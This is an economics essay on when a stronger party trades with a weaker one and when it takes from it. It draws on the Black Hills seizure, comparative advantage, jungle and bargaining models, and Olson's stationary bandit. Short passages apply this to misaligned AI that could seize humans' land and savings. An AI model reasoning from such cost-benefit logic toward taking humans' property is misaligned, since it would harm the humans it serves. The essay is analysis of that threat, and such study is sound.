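# Expropriation versus exchange when the stronger party can enforce or ignore property rights

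## What a stronger party can do with a weaker party's property

One party is stronger than another if it could take the other's goods by force and the other could not prevent it. The stronger party has several ways of getting what the weaker party's property yields. If it wants the weaker party's fields, it can offer a price and accept a refusal, or it can demand the fields and threaten the holders with something worse if they refuse. It can also let the holders stay and tax every harvest, or drive them off.

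The United States did many of the things on this list in its dealings with the Sioux Nation over the Black Hills of South Dakota. The facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States set apart a reservation that included the Hills for the Sioux alone, and agreed that no later cession would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed it. Prospectors trespassed and took gold. In 1876 a government commission brought the Sioux an "agreement" to give up the Hills, along with hunting rights elsewhere, in return for food rations for as long as they needed them. Only one in ten adult men signed, but Congress put the agreement into law in 1877.

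Whether that was a sale, a demand or a seizure depends on some definitions.

### Exchange, coerced exchange and expropriation

An exchange is a transfer that both sides accept while each is free to refuse and keep what it has. In a coerced exchange, the weaker party accepts only because the stronger party would otherwise use force to leave it worse off. Expropriation is taking property without the owner's consent and without full payment. It may be lawful or unlawful, and total or partial. For example, a government can take a whole farm, half of it, or only the right to hunt on it.

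Tribute is a coerced exchange in which a weaker party pays a stronger one, usually repeatedly, to be left alone. A tax follows a standing rule and may fund roads or courts that the payer wants. It is partial expropriation, backed by law, to the extent that the payer has not consented and gets back less than full value.

By these definitions, the Sioux men who signed in 1876 made something close to a coerced exchange, though the most direct threat to them was hunger. (ABA Journal's *Aug. 15, 1876* uses the nickname "Sell or Starve" Act for the statute that Congress passed that August.) For the nine in ten who did not sign, it was expropriation. The Indian Claims Commission, which Congress set up in 1946, similarly concluded after sixteen years of study that the government had exercised eminent domain, the state's power to take private property, rather than negotiated, and had not paid just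 compensation, ABA Journal reports.

Thomas Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* contrasts "taking what you want" with "making someone give it to you". In one of its examples, Persian ambassadors to some Ionian cities were first to promise that the cities would not be harmed if they abandoned their allies, and to threaten slavery and the confiscation of their land only if they refused. The promise mattered as much as the threat, because a victim who expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply.

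Schelling also pointed out that brute force can achieve only what needs no collaboration from the victim, so its usefulness depends on what the stronger party wants. An army can take bare land by expelling the people living on it. But somebody has to plant a harvest, and a stronger party that wants the people's work as well as their land has to give them a reason to keep working, whether wages, fear, or a tax that leaves them enough to live on.

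### Property in law and property in fact

A property right is a claim to control something that others respect or that someone enforces. In *The Meaning of Property Rights*, Cole and Grossman found no consensus on the term even among economists, who often use it differently from lawyers. *Economic Property Rights*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, distinguishes economic rights from legal ones. An economic right is a person's ability, in expectation, to make choices about a thing, such as using it, selling it, giving it away or keeping others off it. A legal right is authority under the law to make those choices. Because an economic right depends on what its holder can expect to do, it is a matter of degree. A farmer with a nine-in-ten chance of keeping the harvest has a stronger economic right than a neighbour with a one-in-two chance, even if both hold the same kind of deed.

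Neither kind of right guarantees the other. A thief can use stolen goods without a legal right to them, and someone with a legal right to walk through Central Park at 11 p.m. may still be robbed there. Squatters hold land less securely than legal owners, which the chapter attributes to the weaker protection they can expect from police and courts, not to the lack of a deed itself.

The economist Geoffrey Hodgson objects that control alone is only possession, and that property involves legally sanctioned rights. Ordinary usage supports him, since few people would call a thief an owner. But both sides agree that whoever has the legal right to something may not control it, which is the danger for a weaker party. In 1868 the Sioux had the law on their side, but they had nobody who would enforce it against the United States.

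*Economic Property Rights* has a third category, natural or moral rights. In 1942 the U.S. Court of Claims in effect put the Sioux's claim in this category when it dismissed their suit, partly because it held that the claim was a moral one not covered by the Constitution's guarantee of just compensation.

### Enforcing, ignoring and rewriting the law

A party strong enough to take property can often run the courts as well. It can then enforce, ignore, or rewrite the weaker party's rights.

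Enforcing means applying the existing rule even when it is inconvenient. Justice Blackmun's opinion in the Sioux case, reprinted in part in Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, cites the treaty promise that no unauthorized persons would ever settle on or even cross the reservation. To enforce that promise, the government would have had to keep the gold seekers out. Ignoring means leaving the rule in place but not acting on it. Prospectors took gold while the treaty was still law, and the commission went ahead with a tenth of the signatures, though the treaty required three-quarters. Rewriting means changing the rule to make the taking lawful, as Congress did in 1877.

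The second and third options can look the same to the people who lose the land, but they may look different to everyone else. An owner who sees officials disregard a rule has some reason to doubt that her own title is secure, whereas a statute that takes land from one named group can leave intact the courts, deeds and contracts that everyone else relies on.

The stronger party may also decide who can complain, and where. The Sioux had no way to sue until Congress passed a special act in 1920. After they lost in 1942, they went to the claims commission, and they got a full rehearing in court only because Congress passed another act in 1978 that set aside the bar created by the earlier judgment. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1877 Act was a taking, and that the government owed $17.1 million, the market value of the Hills in 1877, plus interest since then. At the 5% rate that ABA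 Journal gives, simple interest brings the total to about $105 million. The stronger party's own legislature and courts thus restored a legal right that it had overridden a century earlier, but only as a right to money, and the United States kept the Hills.

### Comparative advantage

The usual explanation for why a stronger party would buy what it could take starts from comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than the other party does, even if it is worse at making everything.

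Suppose that in a day the stronger party can make 10 machines or 10 units of food, or any mix in between, and that the weaker party can make 1 machine or 2 units of food.

| | Machines per day | Food per day | Machines forgone per unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger party | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Weaker party | 1 | 2 | ½ |

The stronger party is ten times as good at making machines and five times as good at growing food. But it gives up a whole machine for each unit of food it grows, while the weaker party gives up only half a machine. Both therefore benefit from trading at any rate between half a machine and one machine per unit of food. At a rate of three-quarters, the stronger party gains a quarter of a machine per unit, because it gets the food for ¾ of a machine instead of giving up a whole one to grow it. The weaker party also gains a quarter, because it receives ¾ of a machine for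 food that it gave up ½ to grow. Together they have half a machine more per unit than they would have had without trading, and neither has worked longer. This surplus is called the gains from trade.

The price could fall anywhere between half a machine and one machine per unit. The weaker party gets almost the whole surplus if the price is near one machine, and the stronger party gets almost all of it if the price is near half a machine. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that the theory predicts that both sides benefit but doesn't determine how they divide the benefit.

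The idea goes back to Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (first edition 1817). In his example a year's supply of cloth takes the labour of 100 men in England and 90 in Portugal, and a year's supply of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal is better at making both, but it still gains by making wine and importing English cloth, because it gets more cloth by trading wine than by using the same labour to make cloth itself.

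Ricardo added that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would gain even more than they do from trade if England's capital and labour moved to Portugal and made everything there. He thought this did not happen because owners fear for capital outside their immediate control and people dislike leaving home for a strange government and new laws. Trade in his example provides part of the benefit while leaving resources in place under their present owners, which a conqueror does not have to do.

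### Trade compared with taking

The gains in the table are relative to not trading. A stronger party can also compare trading with taking, and in that comparison the same numbers look much worse for the weaker party.

Let the weaker party put its whole day into food and sell both units at ¾. The stronger party pays 1½ machines for food that would have cost it 2 machines to grow, and gains ½. Even at the lowest price the weaker party would accept, it gains only 1. If it simply takes the food, it gains 2. Trade wins only if the taking has costs of its own, and it is easy to see how large they must be. Write *G* for the stronger party's gain from trade, *V* for the value to it of what it could take, and *C* for everything the taking would cost it, in fighting, in damage, and in whatever it loses afterwards. Trade is the better choice when

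*G* > *V* − *C*.

At a price of ¾, that requires *C* to exceed 1½ machines a day.

The gap between the stronger party's gains from taking and from trading can grow. Suppose the weaker party produces little because its tools are poor, and the stronger party could get 6 units of food a day from the same land, net of its own effort. Taking the land is then worth 6 machines a day to the stronger party. It could still gain at most 1 machine a day by trading, because that limit depends on how much the weaker party can produce and on both sides' costs. So a party that gets better at using other people's land has more reason to take it, but may have no more reason to trade.

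*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, changes Ricardo's story so that a dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator should still use comparative advantage to allocate labour, assigning wine and cloth to whichever country gives up less to make them. But whether the Portuguese benefit now depends on what the dictator wants. In Ricardo's version, Portugal was guaranteed a share of the gains because it could always refuse to trade and support itself.

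Economists have often avoided the problem by assuming either that property rights are perfectly enforced or that taking uses no resources. Edgeworth, a founder of modern exchange theory, wrote in 1881 that self-interested people may act with the consent of those they affect, which he called contract, or without it, which he called war. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, complain that the discipline went on to build its standard models on contract alone, with perfect and costless enforcement of property rights. Such models exclude taking. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, went to the other extreme and modelled a society in which a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has without using any resources, which amounts to setting *C* at zero.

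Actual costs lie between these extremes, and they are not small. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite figures that put world military spending at roughly 2.3% of world output in 2023, compared with estimates of 0.01% to 0.2% of national output for the cost of trade restrictions. The difference is more than tenfold, although the figures are not fully comparable, since armies do more than guard or seize property and the trade estimates count only lost efficiency.

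Insecure property can even spoil the gains from trade on Ricardo's own terms, measured against no trade at all. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a country with two equal groups, in which land yields oil and labour yields either butter or guns. A share σ of the land, whose total is *T*, is secure. The groups divide the rest in proportion to their guns. If the country sells oil abroad at a price *p*, counted in butter, each group ends up spending

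*p*(1 − σ)*T* / 4

on guns, so that together they burn up half the value of the oil from the contested land. Now let the country open its borders when the world price is a little above the price at home. The gain from exporting oil is tiny at first, but dearer oil makes the contested land more worth fighting over, and spending on guns rises in step with the price. The country ends up poorer than if it had stayed closed. Only at a considerably higher price do the gains from trade overtake the extra cost of arming. The two groups in this model are evenly matched, so it does not describe a strong party facing a weak one, but it does undercut the hope that opening trade must leave everyone better off while ownership is in dispute.

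The question is therefore when the best available trade is better for the stronger party than the best available taking. "Taking" has to include demands, tribute and taxes as well as seizure, because when seizure would use too many resources, the stronger party may be able to get what it wants with fewer by making [a threat](#).

People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. Humans and their institutions own land, power stations and savings that might be useful to AI systems. If such systems could one day take these things and nobody could stop them, humans would be the weaker party. Much of the concern is about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers or users do not want. Some people have seen comparative advantage as a reason to trust powerful AIs, a view that *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* sets out to rebut. Others hope AIs will keep the property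 law that protects humans.

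## When threatening or fighting pays more than buying

### When taking costs nothing

If taking costs nothing (*C* = 0), the stronger party has no reason to pay for anything it wants, and the weaker party keeps whatever is left. Piccione and Rubinstein call such a world "the jungle" and worked out how much would be left.

The jungle model has a fixed stock of goods and a group of people whom everyone can rank from strongest to weakest, with no ties. Each person can consume only a limited amount, which economists describe as having a bounded consumption set. The model otherwise copies the textbook model of a market, but people start with a place in the ranking instead of goods to trade.

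A jungle equilibrium is a division of the goods in which nobody wants anything they could take, whether from a weaker person or from what lies unclaimed. Such an equilibrium always exists. If the strongest person picks her favourite bundle from the whole stock, the second strongest picks from what remains, and so on down the ranking, nobody will want to take anything from someone weaker or from what is left over, because each person has already passed over those goods. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that there is only one equilibrium if people's preferences and consumption limits are mathematically smooth enough.

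One of their examples has two people and three goods. There is 1 unit of the first good, 2½ of the second and 2 of the third, and neither person can consume more than 3 units altogether. Both have the utility function

3*x*₁ + 2√(3 + *x*₂) + 2√(3 + *x*₃),

which means that they like the first good far more than the other two, and like those two equally, with each extra bit of either adding less than the bit before. The stronger person takes the whole unit of the first good and fills her remaining capacity with 1 unit each of the others. The weaker person gets what she leaves, which is none of the first good, 1½ units of the second and 1 of the third.

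If the stronger person's capacity grows from 3 units to 4, she takes another half unit each of the second and third goods, and the weaker person's holding falls from 2½ units to 1½. If her capacity reaches 5½, he has nothing left. His strength and needs are the same in each case. He kept something in the original example only because she had reached her capacity.

Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without limits on consumption the strongest person would get everything. They argue that people can physically consume only so much, and that the desire for ever more wealth is mostly a desire for status or for influence over how society allocates its resources. Standard market models leave out these desires too. This defence is reasonable for food and houses, but much weaker if the stronger party wants land to resell or materials to build with, since it may then have a use for nearly everything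 the weaker party owns.

The equilibrium is also efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The strongest person already has the best bundle available, so any change that does not hurt her must leave that bundle alone. The same then holds for the second strongest, given what the first has taken, and so on down to the weakest. Economists often cite a theorem of this kind in favour of competitive markets, and Piccione and Rubinstein partly meant to show how little it establishes, since a division in which one person owns everything is also efficient.

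In one example, a chief owns all the houses in a town and cares only about gold. Some merchants want one house each, and each has a different amount of gold. If the merchants rank in the same order by strength as by gold, each gets the same house whether they buy from the chief or take from him. An observer who saw only who lived where could not tell whether the houses had been bought or taken, although the merchants pay only if they buy.

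Efficiency is harder to achieve when people have to produce the goods. There may be several ways to make what the stronger person wants, and some leave more for the weaker person than others. Piccione notes that a stronger person who chooses the inputs without caring about the weaker one has no reason to pick the less wasteful method.

### Threats before trade

In the jungle model, people only take and never trade. Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, let a stronger party do both. They classify each possible division of the goods as contested or uncontested. The stronger party can impose any contested division, but property rights protect the uncontested ones. The stronger party first threatens to impose a contested division, and the two sides then bargain over whether they can both do better.

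In the worked example there are 4 units each of two goods, and the weaker party begins with all of them. The stronger party can seize any bundle of *x* units of the first good and *y* of the second, up to the 4 that exist of each, as long as

4*x* + 3*y* ≤ 16.

The stronger party's utility is *x* times *y*, and the weaker party's is the sum of the square roots of its two amounts, so both prefer balanced bundles.

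If the stronger party could only seize, it would take 2 units of the first good and 2⅔ of the second, which is the jungle outcome. This leaves both sides with lopsided bundles, so both can gain by swapping some of one good for the other. The best threat to make before the swap depends on who will dictate its terms.

| Who dictates the terms of trade | Stronger party threatens to take | Which would leave the weaker party | Stronger party after trade | Weaker party after trade |
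|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker party | 2 and 2⅔ | 2 and 1⅓ | about 2.3 of each | about 1.7 of each |
| The stronger party | 1 and 4 | 3 and 0 | 3¼ of each | ¾ of each |

In the second row, the stronger party threatens to seize a bundle of 1 and 4, even though this is worth less to it than the jungle bundle (a utility of 4 instead of 5⅓). The threat is effective because it would leave the weaker party with 3 units of one good and none of the other, which is the worst that the stronger party can do to it. The weaker party will then accept just ¾ of each good, which is exactly as good for it as 3 and 0. A stronger party with bargaining power therefore threatens whatever would hurt the other side most, even if it would gain more from a different seizure.

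The weaker party can do even worse if each good is useless to it without the other, as a left shoe is without a right one. Having 3 units of one good and none of the other is then no better than having nothing. A stronger party that dictates terms can therefore get all the goods through a trade that the weaker party, once threatened, has no reason to refuse.

Houba and Luttens conclude that the jungle outcome rarely matches what people own when coercion ends and voluntary trade begins. The stronger party will usually have moved to a different position, chosen for its effect on the bargaining. In their model, there are also limits to what a well-meaning third party could do by handing out goods at the start, because the stronger party can overturn a contested division. Even a secure owner has fewer options than in an ordinary market, because she must avoid trades that would leave her with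 goods the stronger party could then seize.

All this assumes that a division stays secure once both sides agree to it, and that threats take no effort. Houba and Luttens relax the second assumption in an appendix, where coercion takes effort and may fail. The stronger party then contests a division only if what it expects to win is worth the effort.

### The bargaining range

Fighting takes lives and money, and often damages the thing in dispute. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) builds on the fact that both sides could avoid these losses by agreeing on a division in advance.

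Suppose two sides dispute an asset worth 100 to either of them. The stronger side has a 90% chance of winning a fight, which would cost it 15 and the weaker side 5. The stronger side can therefore expect 90 − 15 = 75 from fighting, and the weaker side can expect 10 − 5 = 5. The stronger side prefers any settlement that gives it more than 75, and the weaker side prefers any that leaves it more than 5, so both would rather settle than fight if the stronger side gets between 75 and 95. The width of this bargaining range, 20, is the sum of the two sides' fighting costs.

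More generally, if the asset is worth *V*, the stronger side wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the stronger side *s* and the weaker side *w*, then the stronger side's part of the settlement lies between

*pV* − *s* and *pV* + *w*.

The weaker side's part shrinks as victory becomes cheaper and more certain for its opponent.

| Chance that the stronger side wins | Cost to the stronger side | Cost to the weaker side | Stronger side gets | Weaker side gets |
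|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | 5 | 75 to 95 | 5 to 25 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 85 to 95 | 5 to 15 |
| 99% | 5 | 1 | 94 to 100 | 0 to 6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The last row is the jungle again, with a stronger party that can use everything.

The more either side would lose by fighting, the worse the settlement it will accept. If the weaker side's cost in the first row rose from 5 to 15, fighting would be worth −5 to it. It would then hand over the whole asset and pay up to 5 more in tribute to be left alone. If fighting would cost the stronger side more than 90, its threat to fight is empty, because it would be better off walking away.

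The two sides may value the asset differently. Suppose it is land worth 100 to the stronger side and 40 to the weaker side, which owns it. In a free sale, the owner would accept no less than 40. Under the threat of a fight, with the odds and costs in the first row, the stronger side will pay at most 25, because it can expect 75 by fighting. The owner can expect 0.1 × 40 − 5 = −1 from fighting, so it is better off accepting any payment. The two sides might well sign a treaty at a price of 20. This would avoid bloodshed, but the owner would receive half the minimum it would have accepted if it were free to refuse. The stronger side would prefer paying 40 to fighting only if a fight cost it more than 30.

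A peaceful, paid exchange may therefore still be unfair. In *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on treaties between the U.S. government and American Indians, Wood (1992) concluded that the government used its superior military strength to reduce the prices it paid for Indian land.

Two sides may fail to agree even when there are settlements both would accept. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) had experimental subjects bargain, knowing that they would fight if they failed to agree. More unequal strengths made fighting more likely when the subjects chose their own demands, but not when an outside mediator proposed the division. Herbst and colleagues attribute this difference to strategic uncertainty, since each side has to guess what the other will demand, which is apparently harder when the sides are unequal. When subjects who chose their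 own demands did reach a bargain, it reflected their fighting strengths, as the theory predicts.

### Raid or trade

If fighting wastes resources that a settlement would save, it is puzzling that anyone fights. Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) examines this puzzle in land disputes between American Indians and white settlers. Treaties were common and battles rare until about 1830, after which warfare increased. The article uses tools that economists had developed to explain modern legal disputes, according to a short summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, also titled *Raid or Trade?*.

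In their model, each side first decides whether to press its claim or drop it. If both press, they either negotiate a transfer or fight. A side drops its claim when it would lose more by pressing it than it could hope to gain. The landowner in the example above, who can expect −1 from a fight, is in this position. If the stronger side knows this, it may be able to move onto the land without resistance and without paying even a token price. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that tribes often seemed inclined to drop their claims at first when settlers intruded. So an absence of battles can mean either that the two sides traded or that one of them gave up.

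Better military technology does not by itself explain the turn to war. Suppose that new weapons give the stronger side a 99% chance of winning and reduce the costs of fighting to 5 and 1, as in the third row of the table. The weaker side now gets at most 6, so the price should fall, but both sides still prefer a settlement to a fight.

A lower cost of fighting makes peace more fragile because a settlement saves only what the parties would have lost by fighting. If their combined cost of fighting falls from 20 to 6, so does the saving. Negotiation also has costs, since the parties need interpreters and meetings and have to survey and monitor boundaries. If all this costs 10, a settlement is worthwhile when fighting would cost 20, but not when it would cost 6. A party that used to buy can therefore turn to raiding even if negotiating is no harder than before.

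Misjudged strength works in much the same way. Suppose the stronger side correctly puts its chance of winning at 90%, but the weaker side thinks it is only 60%. If fighting would cost the stronger side 15 and the weaker side 5, the stronger side insists on at least 90 − 15 = 75 and the weaker side on at least 40 − 5 = 35. Those demands total 110, but there is only 100 to divide. With an asset worth 100, the range disappears whenever the two sides' combined overconfidence, in percentage points, exceeds their combined cost of fighting. That threshold is 20 points in the first row of the table and 6 in the third. An overwhelming advantage should leave less room for such mistakes if the weaker side can see it.

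Unclear ownership makes buying less attractive even when the price is low. A buyer who pays one group for land may find that another group also claims it, or that the people who signed could not bind the rest. Suppose undisturbed possession is worth 100 to the buyer, but a purchase has only a 70% chance of securing it and is otherwise worth nothing. The purchase is then worth at most 70, even if the land is free. If fighting is worth 75 and would settle every claim at once, the stronger side will fight. The American Conservative applies this part of the model to the Plains Indians, who moved with the bison herds and found it hard to enforce claims to particular land, which made trading with them more costly.

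The calculation so far has treated each side as a single decision-maker that bears all of its own costs. Until the United States had a large standing army, settlers and their local militias did most of the fighting over Indian land, which gave settlers a reason to prefer a peaceful deal, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. With an army available, other taxpayers bear most of the cost. If settlers bear only 3 of the 15, fighting is worth 87 to them instead of 75, so they will accept nothing below 87. The fight is just as wasteful for the country as a whole, but the weaker side can now get at most 13 instead of 25.

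Some people may gain from the fighting itself. The American Conservative says that the standing army created military bureaucrats whose careers and budgets depended on continued fighting. Suppose the people who decide on war bear none of its cost and gain promotions or larger budgets worth 6 to them. Fighting is then worth 96 to them, but the weaker side would concede at most 95. No settlement would be acceptable to both, even though both nations would be better off with one.

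The argument that a stronger party will trade because fighting is expensive holds only if the people who decide whether to fight bear the expense. A society's total losses from a war may therefore be a poor guide to whether its leaders will start one.

### Why poorer sides may fight harder

The bargaining range is defined for fixed odds of winning, but each side can improve its odds by spending more on fighting. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to invest relatively more in the conflict.

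A simplified model shows how this can happen. Two sides have 75 and 25 units of resources. Each divides its resources between production and fighting, and they split everything produced in proportion to what each put into fighting. When each side chooses the best division for itself given the other's choice, both put 25 units into fighting, which is a third of the richer side's resources and all of the poorer side's. The richer side produces 50 with the rest, and each side ends up with 25, despite the richer side's initial three-to-one advantage. The fighting has used up half of what they could have produced together.

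The poorer side puts all its resources into fighting because what it can win is large compared with what it owns. If it put a unit into production instead, the output would go into the common total, and the poorer side would keep only its share. Hirshleifer used the paradox to explain, among other things, why politics redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

He also gave an exception that matters a good deal for a very weak party. The richer side increases its share when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in fighting effort produces a large advantage in winnings. In the simplified model, this happens if the two sides split the product in proportion to the fourth power of their fighting effort, so that a side that puts in 20% more gets about twice as much as the other. The poorer side still puts all of its 25 units into fighting. The richer side now puts in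 about 35, produces about 40 with the rest, and keeps about 32 of that. Its share rises from 75% of the resources to 79% of the income.

Being poor is also different from being badly armed. Suppose both sides have 50 units and again split the product in simple proportion, but each unit one side spends on fighting counts nine times as much as the other's. The badly armed side spends 37½ units on fighting, three times as much as its opponent, but gets only 12½ of the 50 units they produce. So the paradox offers some hope to a party that is outnumbered or short of money, but much less to one whose weapons are far less effective than the other side's.

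Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the theory in 24 experiments with 279 people, who chose between productive activity and conflict over many rounds. Some subjects kept the same partner throughout, while others got a new one at random each round. The experimenters compared the choices with those predicted by the Nash equilibrium, in which each side does what is best for itself given what the other does, and by cooperation, which gives the two sides a larger combined income.

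The results supported the paradox of power and were much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to cooperation. Durham and colleagues found some drift towards cooperation, which was stronger among subjects who kept the same partner, and stronger in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole. When one partner departed from the Nash prediction, the other tended to depart in the same direction. The experimenters took this as a sign that people who deal with each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate, though even the fixed partners mostly kept fighting for a larger share.

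## Why a ruler may protect producers and tax them

Two sides that fight over what they produce waste much of it. A party strong enough to keep out all rivals can instead let people produce, protect them from other thieves, and collect a regular share.

### Roving and stationary bandits

Olson (1993) says in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that he got this idea from reading about a Chinese warlord. In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxed the population heavily and kept much of the proceeds. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits and defeated the fairly large army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits. This seems odd at first, because Feng stole from them continually instead of leaving as the bandits did.

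According to Olson, the two kinds of theft affect production differently. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit will take it. People who expect this have little reason to plant or save, and soon there is little to steal. A stationary bandit holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. People can invest whatever he leaves them this year, and he can tax the results next year. He also has a reason to forbid murder, because he would lose the victims' taxes. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and thinks the usual comparison to a predator, such as a wolf hunting elk, is misleading.

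### How much a settled ruler takes

Suppose people produce 100 units a year when untaxed and less as the tax rate *t* rises, so that output is 100(1 − *t*). The ruler's revenue is the tax rate times output, or 100*t*(1 − *t*).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Producers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 25% | 75 | 18¾ | 56¼ |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18¾ | 6¼ |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

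Revenue peaks at a tax rate of 50 percent, where output is 50 and the ruler collects 25. If he raised the rate by another percentage point, he would gain about half a unit of revenue from the higher rate and lose about as much because people would produce less.

The same formula shows why several thieves do worse than one. Suppose nine bands each take a tenth of whatever people produce. Output is then 10, and each band gets 1. A band that cut its own share to 5% would raise output to 15 but get only 0.75, because most of the benefit would go to the other eight, so no band has a reason to take less. If one band drives out the rest and takes half, it collects 25, and the producers keep 25 instead of 1. The band gains even if it uses 23 of its 25 to keep the others away.

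None of this requires the ruler to care about his subjects, and Olson did not think a ruler would stop short of the revenue-maximising rate. He cited the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the late Roman Empire as rulers who collected about as much as they could. In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, a weaker person's only protection is the stronger person's limited appetite. Olson gave a reason to doubt that a ruler's limited appetite would leave much for others. Palaces are expensive, but he thought the main social costs of autocrats came from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains.

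*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1998, first published in 1996) developed the argument into a model in which the ruler also pays for public goods, such as order and roads. If he collects half of any increase in output, for example, he will pay for something only if it adds at least twice its cost. He builds an irrigation ditch that costs 10 and adds 30 to output, because it brings him 15. A road that costs 10 and adds 15 would make the country richer, but he doesn't build it because it would bring him only 7½.

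Rulers who earn income in the economy they tax have a reason to tax it less. Suppose a ruling group earns a third of all income after tax. Its best tax rate is then a quarter, which gives it 18¾ in tax and 18¾ in earnings, or 37½ in total. A rate of one half would give it only 33⅓. A group that earns half of all income does best by collecting no tax for itself. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, likewise found that a ruling group with a large enough stake in the economy taxes only to pay for public goods.

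That result depends on McGuire's assumption that everyone pays the same rate. If the ruling group can exempt itself, and its own earnings do not depend on what the others produce, it again taxes the others at a rate of one half.

Whether to protect producers also depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. A ruler who expects no future in power behaves like a roving bandit. Olson pointed out that a ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any convenient asset worth more than the tax it will yield that year. Suppose a mill is worth 60 and yields 5 a year in tax. Leaving interest aside, a ruler who expects to last 20 years will collect 100 from it and should leave it alone, whereas one who expects to last 10 will collect 50 and should seize it.

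### Takers who deter other takers

A strong taker can also protect property without meaning to. In *The Emergence of Enforcement*, a working paper from the Centre for Studies in Economics and Finance in Naples, Anderlini, Felli and Piccione (2024) start from the jungle but make taking costly. People first choose either to cooperate, which increases their wealth but rules out taking from others, or to prepare to take. Those who prepared can then take from anyone they have power over. Each extra unit costs more to take than the last. Taking costs less when the victim has stolen a lot, presumably because stolen goods are ones that people can store and carry off.

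Suppose two people start with 100 each and would have 110 each if they cooperated. The stronger one does best by taking 80 from the weaker one. Doing so reduces his own holdings by 60 under the paper's formula, though its worked example also uses 40. Either way he ends up with at least 120, more than the 110 he would get from cooperating, so they do not cooperate and the weaker one is left with 20.

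A third, stronger person can now take from both. If the other two cooperate, he takes 40 from each, and they keep 70 each. If the middle person instead took 80 from the weakest, he would become the easiest target. The strongest person would then take 120 from him and nothing from the weakest, leaving the middle person with 20 at most. So the middle person cooperates, and the weakest keeps 70.

Anderlini and colleagues prove that, with enough people, there is always an equilibrium in which only the top person takes and everyone else cooperates. The number of people required does not depend on how the others rank among themselves. The proof requires that one person have power over all the rest and that the costs of taking be neither too high nor too low. If taking cost very little, the top person would want to take everything from everyone. If many people rank directly below the top person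 and each has someone weaker to rob, there can also be an equilibrium in which they all do so.

Unlike Olson's ruler, the top person in this model is not looking after his tax base. In the example, he would be better off if the middle person did steal, because he could then take 120 instead of 80, at a lower cost per unit. The weakest person is protected against the middle one as a side effect. His only protection against the top person is the cost of taking from him.

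### When the land is worth more than the people on it

Olson's rancher protects his cattle as long as cattle are the best use of the pasture. In the tax example, the ruler gets 25 a year by letting the producers stay. He would gain by evicting them if using the land himself, or giving it to someone who would pay him more, brought in more than 25 a year after costs, including the cost of eviction. If eviction costs 100 and he could have earned 5% a year on that money, he needs another 5 a year from the land to make up for it.

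A ruler will evict the producers if he gains from it, even when it makes the country poorer. Suppose the producers make 50 a year and he takes half in tax. If his own use of the land would yield 30 after all costs, evicting them makes him 5 richer but reduces total output by 20. As with trade, the danger to the producers grows as the stronger party's own methods improve, even if they are as productive as before.

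A better tax would keep producers on the land for longer. For comparison, McGuire uses a lump-sum tax, a fixed charge that does not rise with output. Since people keep everything they make beyond the charge, it does not discourage them from working. If the ruler could collect 60 a year this way, producers would make the full 100 and keep 40, and the ruler would gain from evicting them only if his own use of the land yielded more than 60.

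The argument for protecting producers therefore applies to things that lose their value when the owner leaves or stops working, such as a surgeon's skill, next year's harvest, or a workshop that only its owner knows how to run. Someone who seizes these gets very little. But land, ore, gold and grain already in the barn keep most of their value without the owner.

Wittenberg's *Predatory equilibria* similarly distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In an earlier model by Hirshleifer, people fight over a fixed resource, such as a gold field or rich farmland, and fighting does not use it up. In Wittenberg's model, they fight over what they produce, so if they put too much effort into taking, there is less to take. This gives a thief who thinks ahead a reason for restraint that he lacks in Hirshleifer's model.

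Much property is a mixture of the two. An irrigated field is worth more with the family that knows how to manage the water, but if the ruler learns this from them, he has less to lose by evicting them. If other farmers could do the same work, he may not need this family.

Even people whose work the ruler needs are not secure as owners. He can take the title to their land and keep them on as tenants, as long as he leaves them enough to make working worthwhile. He gains from keeping them only if they produce more than it takes to support and control them. Olson argued that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own subsistence to make guarding him worthwhile. A stronger party that finds the weaker party's labour this unprofitable has no reason to enslave them or to protect them for the sake of their output.

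### Would comparative advantage protect humans?

Humans own both kinds of wealth. The hope that comparative advantage would protect them from powerful AIs depends on the first kind, mainly their labour.

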